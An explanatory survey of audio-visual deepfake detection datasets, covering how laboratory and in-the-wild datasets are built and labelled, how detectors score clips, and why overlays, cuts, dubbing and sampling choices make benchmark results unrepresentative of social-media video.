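# Audio-visual deepfake detection datasets and how well they represent social media

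## What an audio-visual deepfake dataset contains

An audio-visual deepfake is a video of a person in which AI has generated or altered the face, the voice or both. An audio-visual deepfake dataset is a collection of clips of people talking, each labelled as real or fake. Researchers use these clips to train and test detectors, which are programs that try to tell deepfakes from genuine videos. In a laboratory dataset, the researchers generated the fakes, usually from existing or commissioned real footage. An in-the-wild dataset contains fakes that other people made and that had already circulated online.

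Laboratory clips mostly show one person facing the camera in a single shot with clean sound, while videos on social media often have captions, music, cuts between scenes and people talking over one another. *Omni-Fake* (2026) notes that posts have often been heavily re-encoded, edited and reposted across platforms. A dataset is representative if its mix of content, generators (the models or services that produce fakes), processing and difficulty matches that of the videos a detector will meet in use. Anyone choosing data for a detector of posted fakes has to judge how well a score on laboratory clips predicts performance on those videos.

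### Ways to fake a talking person

A face swap replaces the original face with another person's, from eyebrow to chin and cheek to cheek (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026, *The DeepSpeak Dataset*). The room, the head movements and usually the original soundtrack stay the same.

A lip-sync fake keeps the person's identity and changes only the mouth to match a different audio track. Barrington and colleagues made one version with real audio from another video of the same person, and a second with an AI imitation of their voice. The first version is still fake even though its audio is real, because the person never spoke those words in that footage.

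An avatar fake animates a single still image, using a driving video or an audio track to control the movement. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) call this portrait animation in *BabelFake*, a dataset in five languages.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of making fake speech: text-to-speech, which turns written words into audio, and voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording of somebody else but keeps the words. Text-to-speech doesn't reproduce the timing of the original speech, so the lips in the footage no longer match the audio. Voice conversion can preserve the timing and keep the lips matched. Two of the large datasets, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M, specialize in localized fakes, which are clips that are real except for a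 short altered segment, such as one replaced word.

Finally, a generator can create the entire frame, including the background. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes text-to-video systems as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. The boundary between this category and avatar fakes is blurry, so category names can't be safely compared across datasets. For example, *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that animates one picture of a person from a soundtrack. The paper classifies the output as "fully generated", although it would also fit the DeepSpeak definition of an avatar.

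### Four combinations of picture and sound

Since either track can be fake, a clip falls into one of four groups.

| | Real sound | Fake sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Real picture** | Untouched clip | Voice clone laid over genuine footage |
| **Fake picture** | Face swap with its original soundtrack | Voice clone with a mouth redrawn to match |

*FakeAVCeleb* (Khalid, Tariq and colleagues, 2021) covers all four combinations of real or fake video with real or fake audio. The earlier DFDC dataset also contains synthetic voices, but it gives each video one overall label and doesn't record which track is fake. This causes a problem when scoring a detector that examines only the picture. If a clip pairs genuine footage with a cloned voice, the detector has nothing to find, but the clip is labelled "fake" and so counts as a miss.

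Researchers sometimes leave out clips that pair real video with fake audio. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpeechForensics* when they tested on FakeAVCeleb, because their subject was forged faces. Two published scores on the same dataset may therefore cover different clips.

Raza and colleagues went further and released every source clip in all four combinations of real and fake audio and video. The same person in the same room appears under each label, so a change in a detector's output comes from the manipulation rather than a change of subject.

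### How researchers build a laboratory dataset

An audio-visual deepfake dataset starts with real footage. Khalid and colleagues took theirs from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity interviews on YouTube. They kept good-quality clips of one English speaker with a clear, centred face, and rejected anyone wearing a hat, glasses or a mask. Segna and colleagues instead paid participants to record themselves at home by webcam while reading set texts, answering questions and making gestures.

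Each person then needs a partner for the face swap, because swaps between very different faces tend to look wrong. BabelFake pairs people by language, sex, age group and ethnicity, relaxing the last three when no full match exists. To clone speech, it transcribes each recording with speech-recognition software, cleans up the transcript with a language model, and gives the text to a voice-cloning system along with a sample of the voice to imitate.

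Generators fail fairly often. Barrington and colleagues found faces with permanently closed eyes, distorted bodies and black frames. Some generators returned the original video unchanged, and without a check these real clips would have entered the dataset labelled as fake. Raza and colleagues tested their fakes for identity, sharpness, stability and lip-sync, and rejected 13.4% of candidate pairs for their face-swap tool and 44.9% for a generator that transfers one person's movements to a picture of another. After this much filtering, the remaining fakes reflect the researchers' standards as well as the generator's output, whereas a forger may post fakes that the researchers would have rejected.

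The next step is encoding. In MOZAIC, every clip, real or fake, went through the same final video compression, with brightness, colour and loudness evened out, so that a detector couldn't use these properties to tell real from fake. Forgers use this stage to disguise their fakes. According to Gazis and colleagues, they blend edges, match colours and re-encode the result, which often hides the obvious traces.

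Last, the researchers split the clips into a training set, which the detector learns from, and a test set, which is held back for scoring. Many add a validation set for tuning. Careful researchers split by person, not by clip. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) explain in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* why this matters for DeepSpeak. Each version has well over ten thousand videos but only about two hundred people, so every face appears dozens of times. If the same people were in both sets, a detector could score higher by having memorised them.

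An in-the-wild dataset differs in most of these respects. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains media that users of social platforms and of a deepfake-checking site had flagged as possibly manipulated. Its collectors did not choose the people or the generators, and they had no record of how each item was made. Labels in a laboratory dataset come from that record, but here analysts had to judge each item from original sources and visible signs, and they excluded any they could not settle. The dataset is smaller than laboratory ones and much more varied.

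### One clip through a detector

*DFD-Lab* (Rybarczyk, Roszkowski and Komorowski, 2026) describes a typical way to prepare a clip. Software finds the face, crops the picture to it with a small margin, which removes most of the scene, and resizes the crop to 299 by 299 pixels. It then cuts the sequence into windows of 25 frames, each starting 20 frames after the previous one. A ten-second clip at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, so it yields 12 windows. The software also converts the sound into a chart of the energy in each of 64 frequency bands over time, and aligns the chart with the frames.

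A neural network now turns picture and sound into features, lists of numbers that summarise what they contain. Some detectors use the picture features to pick up traces of tampering, such as the seam where a new face meets the old head. Others compare lips with speech. The detector of Liang and colleagues is of the latter sort and uses a tighter crop, 96 by 96 pixels around the mouth. Their network, trained only on genuine videos, produces one feature list from the lips (v) and one from the sound (a) for every frame t. The two lists should be similar when mouth and soundtrack carry the same speech. Over a clip of T frames the matching score is

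S = (1/T) × the sum over all frames of sim(v<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>),

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Real recordings can be slightly out of sync too, so the researchers slide the sound a few frames either way and keep the best average. A low S marks the clip as fake.

Detectors that work on windows or single frames produce many scores, which must be combined into one verdict. Richings and colleagues average the frame scores in one of their models, which is a common choice. Averaging suits a clip that is fake from start to finish. But if only one of the 12 windows contains a replaced word and scores 0.9, while the other eleven score 0.1, the average is about 0.17 and the clip is classified as real. One of the detectors in DFD-Lab takes the maximum over time instead. That could catch the replaced word, but one odd window could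 also cause a genuine clip to be classified as fake.

All of this works only if a face is visible, preferably just one, and the speech comes from that face. *Teacher-Student Structure for Domain Adaptation in Ensemble Audio-Visual Video Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector designed for single-speaker video that can match one person's face with another's voice and then flag an authentic clip for bad lip-sync. An off-screen speaker also causes errors. The shot has to be continuous too, because a window that spans a cut joins two faces or two camera angles, and the jump between them is not a sign of forgery. Chandra and colleagues observe that most video detectors are built on the assumption that any manipulation lasts the whole video and stays within the face.

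The mouth matters most for detectors that compare lips with speech. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation* (2025) reports failures on covered mouths, faces in profile and speakers who barely move their lips. Silence is a problem even for detectors that ignore the sound. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 published detectors on genuine YouTube conversations, and all 16 tended to give the same person a higher fake score when that person was not speaking. *Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency* (2026) reports that lip-speech comparison does well on news, interviews, podcasts and studio recordings. VoxCeleb2, the source of much laboratory footage, consists of interviews.

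### What the scores mean

Suppose a detector gives ten clips the following scores, where higher means more likely fake.

| True label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Fake | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.45, 0.30 |
| Real | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

To get decisions out of these numbers, somebody has to set a threshold. At 0.5 the detector flags four clips, three of them fake.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: three fakes caught and four real clips passed, so 7/10 or 0.70.
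- Precision is the share of flagged clips that really are fake: 3/4 or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags: 3/5 or 0.60.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is high only when both are.

AUC, which some papers call AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Five fakes and five real clips make 25 pairs. The top three fakes each score higher than all five real clips, the fake at 0.45 scores higher than four, and the fake at 0.30 scores higher than three. The fake therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88.

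If we lower the threshold to 0.25, the detector catches all five fakes but wrongly flags two real clips. Recall rises to 1.00, precision falls to 0.71 and accuracy rises to 0.80, while AUC stays at 0.88 because the ranking hasn't changed. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, even if no one has found it.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of real and fake clips. If nine clips in ten are fake, a program that calls everything fake is 90% accurate. Published scores can also be hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. Khalid and colleagues report AUC over individual frames, while Liang and colleagues report it over whole videos. Comparison can also be difficult when a detector returns no answer for some clips, for instance because it finds a face in too few frames. Chandra and colleagues leave such clips out of that detector's score, which is reasonable but means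 the score covers only the clips the detector could process.

### Same-dataset and cross-dataset tests

In a same-dataset test, researchers train a detector on part of a dataset and score it on clips they held back from the same dataset. The people in those clips may be new to the detector, but the recording set-up, generators and encoding are usually the same. A cross-dataset test scores the detector on a different dataset, which introduces distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on.

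Researchers can also run an intermediate test, using a single dataset but leaving one generator's fakes out of training. Raza and colleagues' best detector correctly classified 98.4% of test clips into the four combinations of real or fake picture and sound. When they left the face-swap generator's fakes out of training and tested on those fakes together with the real clips, accuracy fell to 78.3%.

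Richings and colleagues compared two versions of DeepSpeak that share neither people nor exact generators. A detector trained and tested on version 1.1 had an AUC of 0.997 and caught 98.7% of the fakes. On version 2.0, its AUC was 0.902, but it caught only 64.2% of the fakes. The AUC alone doesn't show how large this drop was, because most of the newer fakes still scored higher than most real clips even though more than a third scored below the detection threshold.

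Even that test was fairly easy, because both versions consist of people talking to a webcam and little changed besides the faces and the generators. A test on posted video would change the editing, the sound and the compression at the same time.

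## Collecting and labelling deepfakes from social media

Anyone collecting deepfakes from social media first has to decide which videos the dataset should represent: everything people upload, the fakes that spread widely, or clips that someone doubted enough to have checked. Fakes are much more common in some of these groups than in others, which changes what a detector's score means in practice.

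Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. Deepfake-Eval-2024 has 964 fake videos and 1,072 real ones, so the detector would flag about 771 fakes and 107 real clips, and 88% of the videos it flagged would be fake. In a feed of 10,000 posts with 100 fakes among them, the same detector would flag 80 fakes and 990 real posts, so only 7% of the posts it flagged would be fake.

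A sample of all uploads would give a realistic proportion of deepfakes, but labellers would spend nearly all their time on real posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the work involved. The researchers searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from new accounts in August 2026 and labelled 500 of the results by hand. Of the 400 posts they found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", 43 were deepfakes, or about one in nine. Their definition follows EU law and includes still images and invented events, so fakes of a person talking would be rarer still.

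Of the 100 posts found by searching for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", 32 were deepfakes. That is three times the yield of the topic search, but searching for AI words would have missed almost all of the 43 deepfakes from the topic search, because only one mentioned AI in its caption. Both searches also lean towards popular posts, because the platforms' recommendations determined what the researchers saw. Where view counts were available, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

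### Searching titles, screening accounts and following the news

Searching for the word "deepfake" is the easiest way to collect deepfakes, because uploaders have already labelled the videos. Cho, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, built the RWDF-23 dataset this way between January and May 2023. They searched YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and the Chinese video site Bilibili for the word in English, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and kept only videos whose titles clearly identified them as deepfakes. They also looked through the uploaders' other videos. After removing reposts, they had 2,000 videos from 258 accounts, totalling 48 hours.

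Videos labelled as deepfakes in their titles are mostly entertainment. About 45% of the TikTok videos were dance clips featuring famous people. Cho and colleagues excluded sexual material, and found no deepfakes of Chinese politicians through ordinary searches. They did find some deepfakes of celebrities advertising products, but fraudsters usually have no reason to label their videos as deepfakes. Chandra and colleagues criticise earlier in-the-wild datasets for this reason, arguing that most deepfakes that threaten security are not labelled.

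The dataset is also skewed towards one tool, the open-source face-swap program DeepFaceLab. Cho and colleagues could identify the generator for 465 of the 2,000 videos, from the post, from a watermark or by asking the uploader, and about 75% of those were made with DeepFaceLab. That figure describes only people who credit their software. A few prolific channels also supply much of the material. US accounts made up a tenth of the uploaders whose country the researchers could identify, but posted 43% of the videos of known origin. A score on RWDF-23 therefore depends heavily on the habits of a small number of hobbyists.

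RWDF-23 also has no real clips, so users have to get them from another source. A detector may then separate real from fake by differences between the two sources.

*Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collected Chinese speech from Bilibili, YouTube, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the audio platform Ximalaya. The team reasoned that an account tends to post either real people talking or AI voice-overs, and chose 82 accounts of the first kind and 46 of the second. A collector gave each recording a first label based on the account name, the title and how the voice sounded. Four experts then checked that each recording was real or fake throughout, and the team discarded any that mixed the two. Software cut the remaining recordings at the pauses into pieces of at most ten seconds.

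The discard rule exists because every piece inherits the label of the whole recording. Without the rule, a genuine sentence from a partly fake recording would enter the dataset labelled as fake. The rule also keeps localized fakes like those in LAV-DF out of the dataset.

Every platform in the collection contributes both real and fake speech, so a platform's compression doesn't reveal whether a piece is fake. But the 146,097 pieces are less varied than they might seem, because an account usually keeps the same voice. The 75,220 fake pieces come from 46 accounts, so they may contain only a few dozen synthetic voices. Xie and colleagues split the data by account, for the same reason that other researchers split by person. Most of the fake accounts or titles openly mention AI, so this method, like title search, finds few people who are trying to deceive.

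Researchers can find fakes that were meant to deceive by following the news. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on the Political Deepfakes Incident Database in *Fit for Purpose?*. The database's analysts look through five platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts because the platforms recommend different posts to each. They also follow major news stories and add cases from fact-checkers and other trackers. This method catches fakes that had some public effect but misses those that nobody reported. The material is political, mostly American and almost all in English.

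The database records incidents, so it includes real videos mainly when somebody has wrongly called them fake. The test set has 146 fake videos and only 27 real ones. A detector that labelled every video fake would be 84% accurate, and each real video that a detector mislabels raises its false-alarm rate by almost four percentage points.

### Taking what users flagged: Deepfake-Eval-2024

Chandra and colleagues got most of their material from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where people submitted media to check whether it was fake. The site ran each submission through a set of detectors. It opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the general public in September. Users could paste a link to a post, upload a file, or tag a bot on X that passed the post to the site. The researchers added posts that Community Notes, the X feature through which users attach corrections,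 had flagged as possibly manipulated.

The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The material comes from 88 web domains and is in 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English. The audio includes video soundtracks as well as separate recordings. The paper gives two different totals for the audio files, 1,820 and 1,981, so anyone who needs the exact number would have to count the files in their download.

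The researchers say that a benchmark representing the real threat should contain real and fake items that people find hard to tell apart, include all the popular generation techniques, and be as diverse as what people share online. They conclude that their dataset meets all three criteria, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The range of domains and languages supports the claim of diversity. They argue that the dataset covers the popular techniques because a sample of what was circulating must include every common type of generator. That is plausible for 2024, but there is no record of how each fake was made, so nobody can check it or work out a score for each generator.

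The first criterion makes the dataset unrepresentative in the ordinary sense. People rarely submit videos that are obviously real or obviously fake, so hard cases are over-represented in both classes. Each real clip had given somebody a reason to doubt it, so a detector will probably raise more false alarms on these clips than on everyday posts. The dataset suits fact-checking desks, which receive this kind of clip, but a platform scanning every upload should expect different error rates.

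According to its *FAQ*, TrueMedia.org concentrated on politics and elections, and its terms forbade nude images and images of children. These limits narrowed the selection further and left sexual deepfakes largely absent from the dataset, so a good score on it is no evidence that a detector would catch them.

The published dataset is also a small part of the material TrueMedia.org analysed. In its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), the organisation said it had analysed more than 60,000 items. Deepfake-Eval-2024 has fewer than 6,000. Chandra and colleagues explain what they removed but give no count for each stage, so it is hard to say which stage shaped the sample most.

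They first removed duplicates, including copies with small differences such as cropping. This stops one viral clip from dominating the score. But a fake with ten million views then counts the same as one with fifty views, and the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector gives the same answer for two copies of a post.

Next they removed images and videos with no photorealistic face, such as cartoons, art and scenes without people. Software checked every frame of each video for a face, and people reviewed the videos in which it found none. This filter makes the test fairer to detectors that can only examine faces, but it also makes their scores look better than they would on a feed that includes other fakes, such as invented footage of an explosion. A video that passes the filter doesn't necessarily show a person talking, because a face in a crowd is enough.

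The website closed in January 2025, so submissions stopped. Georgetown University has since taken over the project, and TrueMedia now invites people to request access to a test version. The Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University runs two searchable dashboards, one of professional fact-checks on deepfakes and other manipulated media and one of Community Notes. Both would help a collector find flagged posts, but these would also be skewed towards what people notice and dispute.

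A collector should save the media straight away. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their 75 deepfakes two to four weeks after collecting them, four were no longer available. They publish their labels and post details but not the media, citing EU copyright and privacy rules, so anyone repeating their work will find a few more posts missing each month. Chandra and colleagues distribute their media files, but until May 2027 only to people who can show that they work at a research institution or on deepfake detection.

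### How the clips got their labels

Three people with experience of AI-generated content and four machine-learning interns labelled the items in Deepfake-Eval-2024 as "real", "fake" or "unknown", and the team left out the unknowns. An item was fake if AI had generated or altered it. A genuine item still counted as real if its caption was misleading, someone lied in it or it was taken out of context.

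The labellers first tried to trace each clip's origin. They ran reverse image searches, searched for quotations from the speech, and read reports by fact-checkers such as Snopes and AFP. If they found a longer original, they checked whether its publisher was trustworthy and then compared the two. They also asked ChatGPT where to look, but didn't treat its answer as proof. When the search didn't settle whether a clip was real, they relied on signs in the clip itself, especially the mouth.

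| What the labeller finds | Label |
|---|---|
| Lips are crisp and match the sound perfectly | Real |
| Lips roughly match the sound but look unnatural | Fake |
| Lips and sound are completely out of step, and an original shows that someone dubbed real footage | Real |
| Lips and sound are completely out of step, and no original turns up | Unknown |
| Picture is too poor to judge the mouth | Unknown |
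| Face swap from 2023 or later | Fake |
| Face swap from before 2023 | Unknown |
| Filters or effects | Unknown |
| Heavy editing, but every piece is genuine | Real |

The first rule is risky because a lip-sync fake that looks perfect, and whose original nobody can find, would enter the dataset as real. A detector that correctly flagged it would then be scored as wrong. Nobody knows how often this happened, but experienced people do miss fakes. Five of the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues' coders had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI carried an AI label on the platform, and the coders had spent a long time on each. The platform's labels could be wrong, but this still suggests that the best fakes are the most likely to be mislabelled or missing.

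The rule on picture quality affects scores in the opposite direction. Clips too blurred for a person to read the lips are common on social media and probably difficult for detectors too, so leaving them out makes the test easier than the submissions it was drawn from. Leaving out the unknowns in general has the same effect. Newsrooms would most like help with these clips, but no benchmark built this way can measure how a detector does on them.

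Chandra and colleagues use a date rule for face swaps because an editor can also paste in a face by hand. They rely on research suggesting that most swaps made since 2023 used AI. Some handmade swaps will therefore be labelled as AI fakes, and a detector that looks for traces of a generator will miss them because they have none. The dataset leaves out older swaps unless other evidence showed how they were made, so the scores are weak evidence of how a detector handles older fakes that still circulate.

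The labels had to come from people because detectors could misjudge real videos, such as heavily edited ones. According to TrueMedia.org's *FAQ*, many quick cuts could trigger a suspicious verdict from its detectors. The labelling rules count such a video as real as long as every piece in it is real.

### Honest dubbing

Chandra and colleagues list confusion between dubbed videos and lip-sync fakes among their labellers' common errors. In a dubbed video, a voice actor speaks over genuine footage, usually in another language, so the mouth doesn't match the words. Labellers look for the same mismatch in fakes, but the match in a lip-sync fake may be quite good, so the real clip can have the worse match.

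They label a badly mismatched clip real only if somebody finds the original. That is sensible, but originals are easier to find for a presidential speech than for a local broadcast in a less common language. Obscure dubs will therefore tend to be labelled unknown and left out of the dataset. A detector that compares lips with speech is likely to flag honest dubbing as fake, so leaving out those clips hides some of its false alarms.

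Labelling is also harder when a cloned voice is laid over genuine footage. Deepfake-Eval-2024 can represent such clips because it labels video and audio separately, and most of its videos have a labelled soundtrack. Anyone testing an audio-visual detector that outputs a single verdict has to combine the two labels, and should count a clip as fake if either track is fake. Lin and colleagues removed real videos with fake audio because most of the detectors they tested ignore sound, so their video set is of little use for testing how well a detector uses both tracks.

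### When detectors help to label the audio

A cloned voice and a skilled human impersonator can be impossible to tell apart by ear. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a well-known video of Barack Obama in which the picture was altered with AI, but the voice was the comedian Jordan Peele's own impression. They therefore applied a stricter standard to audio. When the sources didn't establish whether a recording was fake, they labelled it fake only if it seemed wrong to a listener, such as by sounding synthetic or containing an implausible statement, and at least two commercial detectors also gave a probability above 80% that it was fake.

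This way of labelling can inflate detectors' scores. Suppose there are ten cloned recordings that nobody can trace to a source, and two commercial detectors catch the same six and miss the other four. The six enter the dataset as fakes if a listener also noticed something odd, while the other four are labelled unknown and left out. Both detectors then have a recall of 100% on the published data, although their true recall was 60%. Other detectors that rely on similar clues also score higher than they should.

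The real effect is smaller because the rule applied only where sources had failed. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think it probably explains part of the commercial audio detectors' strong results. A comparison between commercial and open-source audio detectors on this dataset is therefore biased in favour of the commercial ones. The video labels don't have this problem.

### How far to trust the labels

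The head of the labelling team reviewed a random tenth of the data, excluding items he or she had originally labelled. The two labels differed for 16 of 243 videos (6.6%). Only five of these were switches between real and fake. In the other 11, one person had chosen "unknown", so the disagreement was about whether the video belonged in the dataset. The labels differed for 27 of 342 audio items (7.9%), and only two of these were switches between real and fake.

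Chandra and colleagues infer from these figures that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy, but the inference is weak. Agreement shows that two labellers applied the same rules in the same way, but both could have mistaken a flawless fake for a real clip. The labellers could also search the web for an original, while most detectors get only the clip. A clip that people could label only by finding its source may contain nothing that a detector could use.

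Lin and colleagues first had ten professional labellers, who had no special knowledge of deepfakes, judge each item without searching for outside evidence. If fewer than eight called an item fake, or any called it real, specialists in political deepfakes then checked it against fact-checks and their knowledge of events. Publishing the ten original votes alongside the final label would show which fakes people can spot unaided.

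However, their definition of fake is much wider. It includes memes, cartoons and simple edits made without AI, and the labellers' instructions list added text, watermarks and meme elements among the visual cues to consider. Under Chandra and colleagues' rules for images, a real picture with added text or stickers still counts as real, so the same captioned photograph could be labelled fake in one dataset and real in the other. If a detector scores differently on the two, part of the gap may come from the definitions. Since captions are so common on social media, a detector trained on labels that treat them as a reason to suspect a fake could also learn to flag ordinary posts.

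News reports that show a deepfake are also hard to label. Lin and colleagues labelled mixed items by their main message, so a genuine news segment about a deepfake can count as real even though part of the picture is fake. A frame-by-frame detector would correctly flag that part. Recording which seconds and which track are fake would be more useful for training and testing, and each user could derive a single label from that record.

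### What "social media dataset" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "deepfakes from social media" for at least three kinds of collection. In the first, only the real footage comes from a platform, and the researchers made the fakes. In the second, the fakes had circulated on social media. In the third, researchers blur, compress or otherwise process laboratory fakes to look as if someone had posted them.

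A comparison table in *Omni-Fake* shows how easily datasets of fakes posted on social media can be confused with datasets that take only their real clips from it. The table's "Social Media" column has a tick for both FakeAVCeleb and Deepfake-Eval-2024. FakeAVCeleb's real clips do come from YouTube, but Khalid and colleagues made its fakes. A reader who relied on the tick might choose FakeAVCeleb to measure how a detector handles posted fakes, which it can't do. Omni-Fake also has a tick, although its talking-head clips come from existing datasets, including FakeAVCeleb, and from generators that researchers ran.

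The term "in-the-wild" doesn't reliably mean that deepfakes were collected from social media either. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses it for RedFace, a dataset whose fakes the researchers made with nine commercial online services. They then simulated how the fakes would spread on social networks. Using these services is an improvement on using only academic generators, because forgers can use them too. But the researchers still chose the faces, and their simulation includes only the kinds of damage they thought of.

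Some collections combine posted clips with laboratory material. DeepFake-MIX, from *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), contains older open datasets, clips from five platforms and newly generated fakes, with disturbances modelled on those in the posted clips. The posted part has over 120,000 fake frames, a little more than an hour of video at 30 frames per second. Among the fakes from known tools, 5,000 come from SimSwap and 150 from DeepFaceLab, the program used to make most of the RWDF-23 videos whose origin is known. An average score over such a mixture mostly reflects the laboratory material, so assessing detection of posted fakes requires a separate score for the platform clips.

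## Checking for overlays, scene changes, several speakers and background sound

Because "social media dataset" can mean such different things, anyone choosing one has to look at the clips. Software can count most of the features that distinguish posted video from laboratory video: text and stickers on the picture, cuts between shots, extra faces and voices, and music. For comparison, the same software should also be run on a few hundred posts from the platform where the detector will be used. The tools make mistakes, especially on fakes, so a person should check some of the results.

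### Captions, watermarks and stickers

An overlay is anything added on top of the picture after filming. Text-recognition software draws a box around the words in a frame, and running it on one frame per second gives the share of a clip that carries text. The share of the face that the text covers is a more useful measure, because most detectors crop the picture to the face. Cropping removes a caption at the bottom of a wide shot, but in a close-up the same caption may run across the chin. Text recognition doesn't find stickers or emojis, so those need an object detector or a human viewer.

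An overlay inside the crop hides skin that might carry traces of tampering. It also adds sharp edges, which may trigger a network trained to find the seam around a pasted face. *Referee* (2025) reports that hands and microphones in front of the mouth disrupt detectors that compare lips with speech, and an overlay there can do the same.

DeepFake-MIX, from *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, provides a direct test of overlays. Its makers gathered over 5,000 clips of news, interviews, vlogs and entertainment from TikTok, YouTube, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Kuaishou. They noted what users and platforms had added to these clips and imitated it on 8,194 videos from three older laboratory datasets, FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DeeperForensics. They added:

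- semi-transparent watermarks, with 20% to 60% opacity, in random positions
- subtitles of different sizes
- scrolling comments, which viewers on some Chinese sites post across the picture, with 60% to 100% opacity
- emojis and stickers of random size and position
- retouching, such as smoother skin and larger eyes.

The random positions are a weakness, because real captions and platform logos mostly keep to fixed places, often away from the face.

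The researchers then trained detectors on each laboratory dataset and tested them with and without overlays. ResNet50 is a general-purpose image network, NPR uses traces that generators leave when they enlarge an image, and FreqNet focuses on fine detail. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training data | Detector | No overlay | Watermark | Subtitles | Scrolling comments | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
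| FaceForensics++ | ResNet50 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| | NPR | 84.9 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| | FreqNet | 71.0 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 34.9 | 55.2 |
| Celeb-DF | ResNet50 | 89.2 | 60.4 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| | NPR | 90.6 | 60.7 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| | FreqNet | 85.7 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 68.6 | 56.7 |
| DeeperForensics | ResNet50 | 99.8 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 67.3 |
| | NPR | 99.0 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 80.5 | 67.2 |
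| | FreqNet | 98.9 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 |

Overlays lower accuracy in all 36 comparisons, by at least 9.8 percentage points. The accuracy of NPR trained on FaceForensics++ drops from 84.9% to between 44.6% and 58.9%. The paper concludes that the overlays that hide the most lower accuracy the most, but only the results for detectors trained on FaceForensics++ fit that well. Scrolling comments lower accuracy the most for those detectors but the least for detectors trained on DeeperForensics, which do worst with watermarks. Because no ranking of overlays applies to all detectors, a user would have to test each type on their own detector.

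Several accuracies are below 50%, which suggests that the overlay biases the detector towards one answer. For example, if 65% of the test clips were fake and a detector called every clip real, it would be 35% accurate. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for real and fake clips in this test, so the overlays could be making the detector miss fakes, label real clips as fake, or both.

The exact figures also need replication. The paper lists a fourth detector, Xception, but 14 of its 15 accuracies are halfway between those of ResNet50 and NPR, allowing for rounding. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the Xception row can't be used as independent evidence. The published averages across overlays also often don't match the individual figures. All four detectors examine only the picture, so the experiment can't show how overlays affect a detector that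 also uses sound.

Retouching is harder to count than text because viewers can't tell for certain whether an app smoothed a face. The DeepFake-MIX paper tests the effect of retouching only on ResNet50. It treats "real" as the positive class, so its "false negatives" are real clips that the detector flagged as fake.

| Retouching | Real clips flagged as fake | Fakes passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 21.7% |
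| Light skin smoothing | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| Heavy skin smoothing | 39.3% | 20.5% |
| Heavy face brightening | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Heavy reshaping of the face | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Heavy eye enlargement | 33.6% | 19.5% |

Light smoothing helped fakes pass as real, while heavy smoothing made the detector mistake genuine people for fakes. This result is a reason to test for retouching, but it is too limited to rely on because it comes from one detector and the effect reverses with strength. Deepfake-Eval-2024 would miss much of the problem because it leaves out videos with filters.

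### Cuts between shots

Shot-boundary software compares neighbouring frames and marks a cut where the picture changes abruptly. *Look Who's Talking* (2021) used PySceneDetect, which detects changes in intensity or brightness, to build a dataset for identifying who is speaking. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018) compared colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour. Either method can miss a jump cut, where a vlogger removes a pause and the background stays the same.

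*VoxDub* (2026), a dataset for automatic dubbing, also checks the position of the face and discards clips in which the face jumps between neighbouring frames. A jump can also mean that the software has switched to another person or lost track of the face, so it is a warning sign and can't replace a count of cuts.

The share of a detector's windows that contain a cut is a better guide to the likely damage than the number of cuts per minute. The DFD-Lab set-up uses windows of 25 frames, with a new window starting every 20 frames, so a 30-second clip at 25 frames per second gives 37 windows. If the editor cuts every three seconds, the clip has nine cuts, and nine of the 37 windows contain frames from two shots.

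Suppose one of those cuts goes from a newsreader to a guest. The cropping software finds a face in every frame, so the network receives perhaps 12 frames of the newsreader followed by 13 of the guest. The jaw, skin and lighting all change at once, as they might in a badly made face swap. If the newsreader keeps talking over the shot of the guest, a detector that compares lip movements with speech also finds a mismatch.

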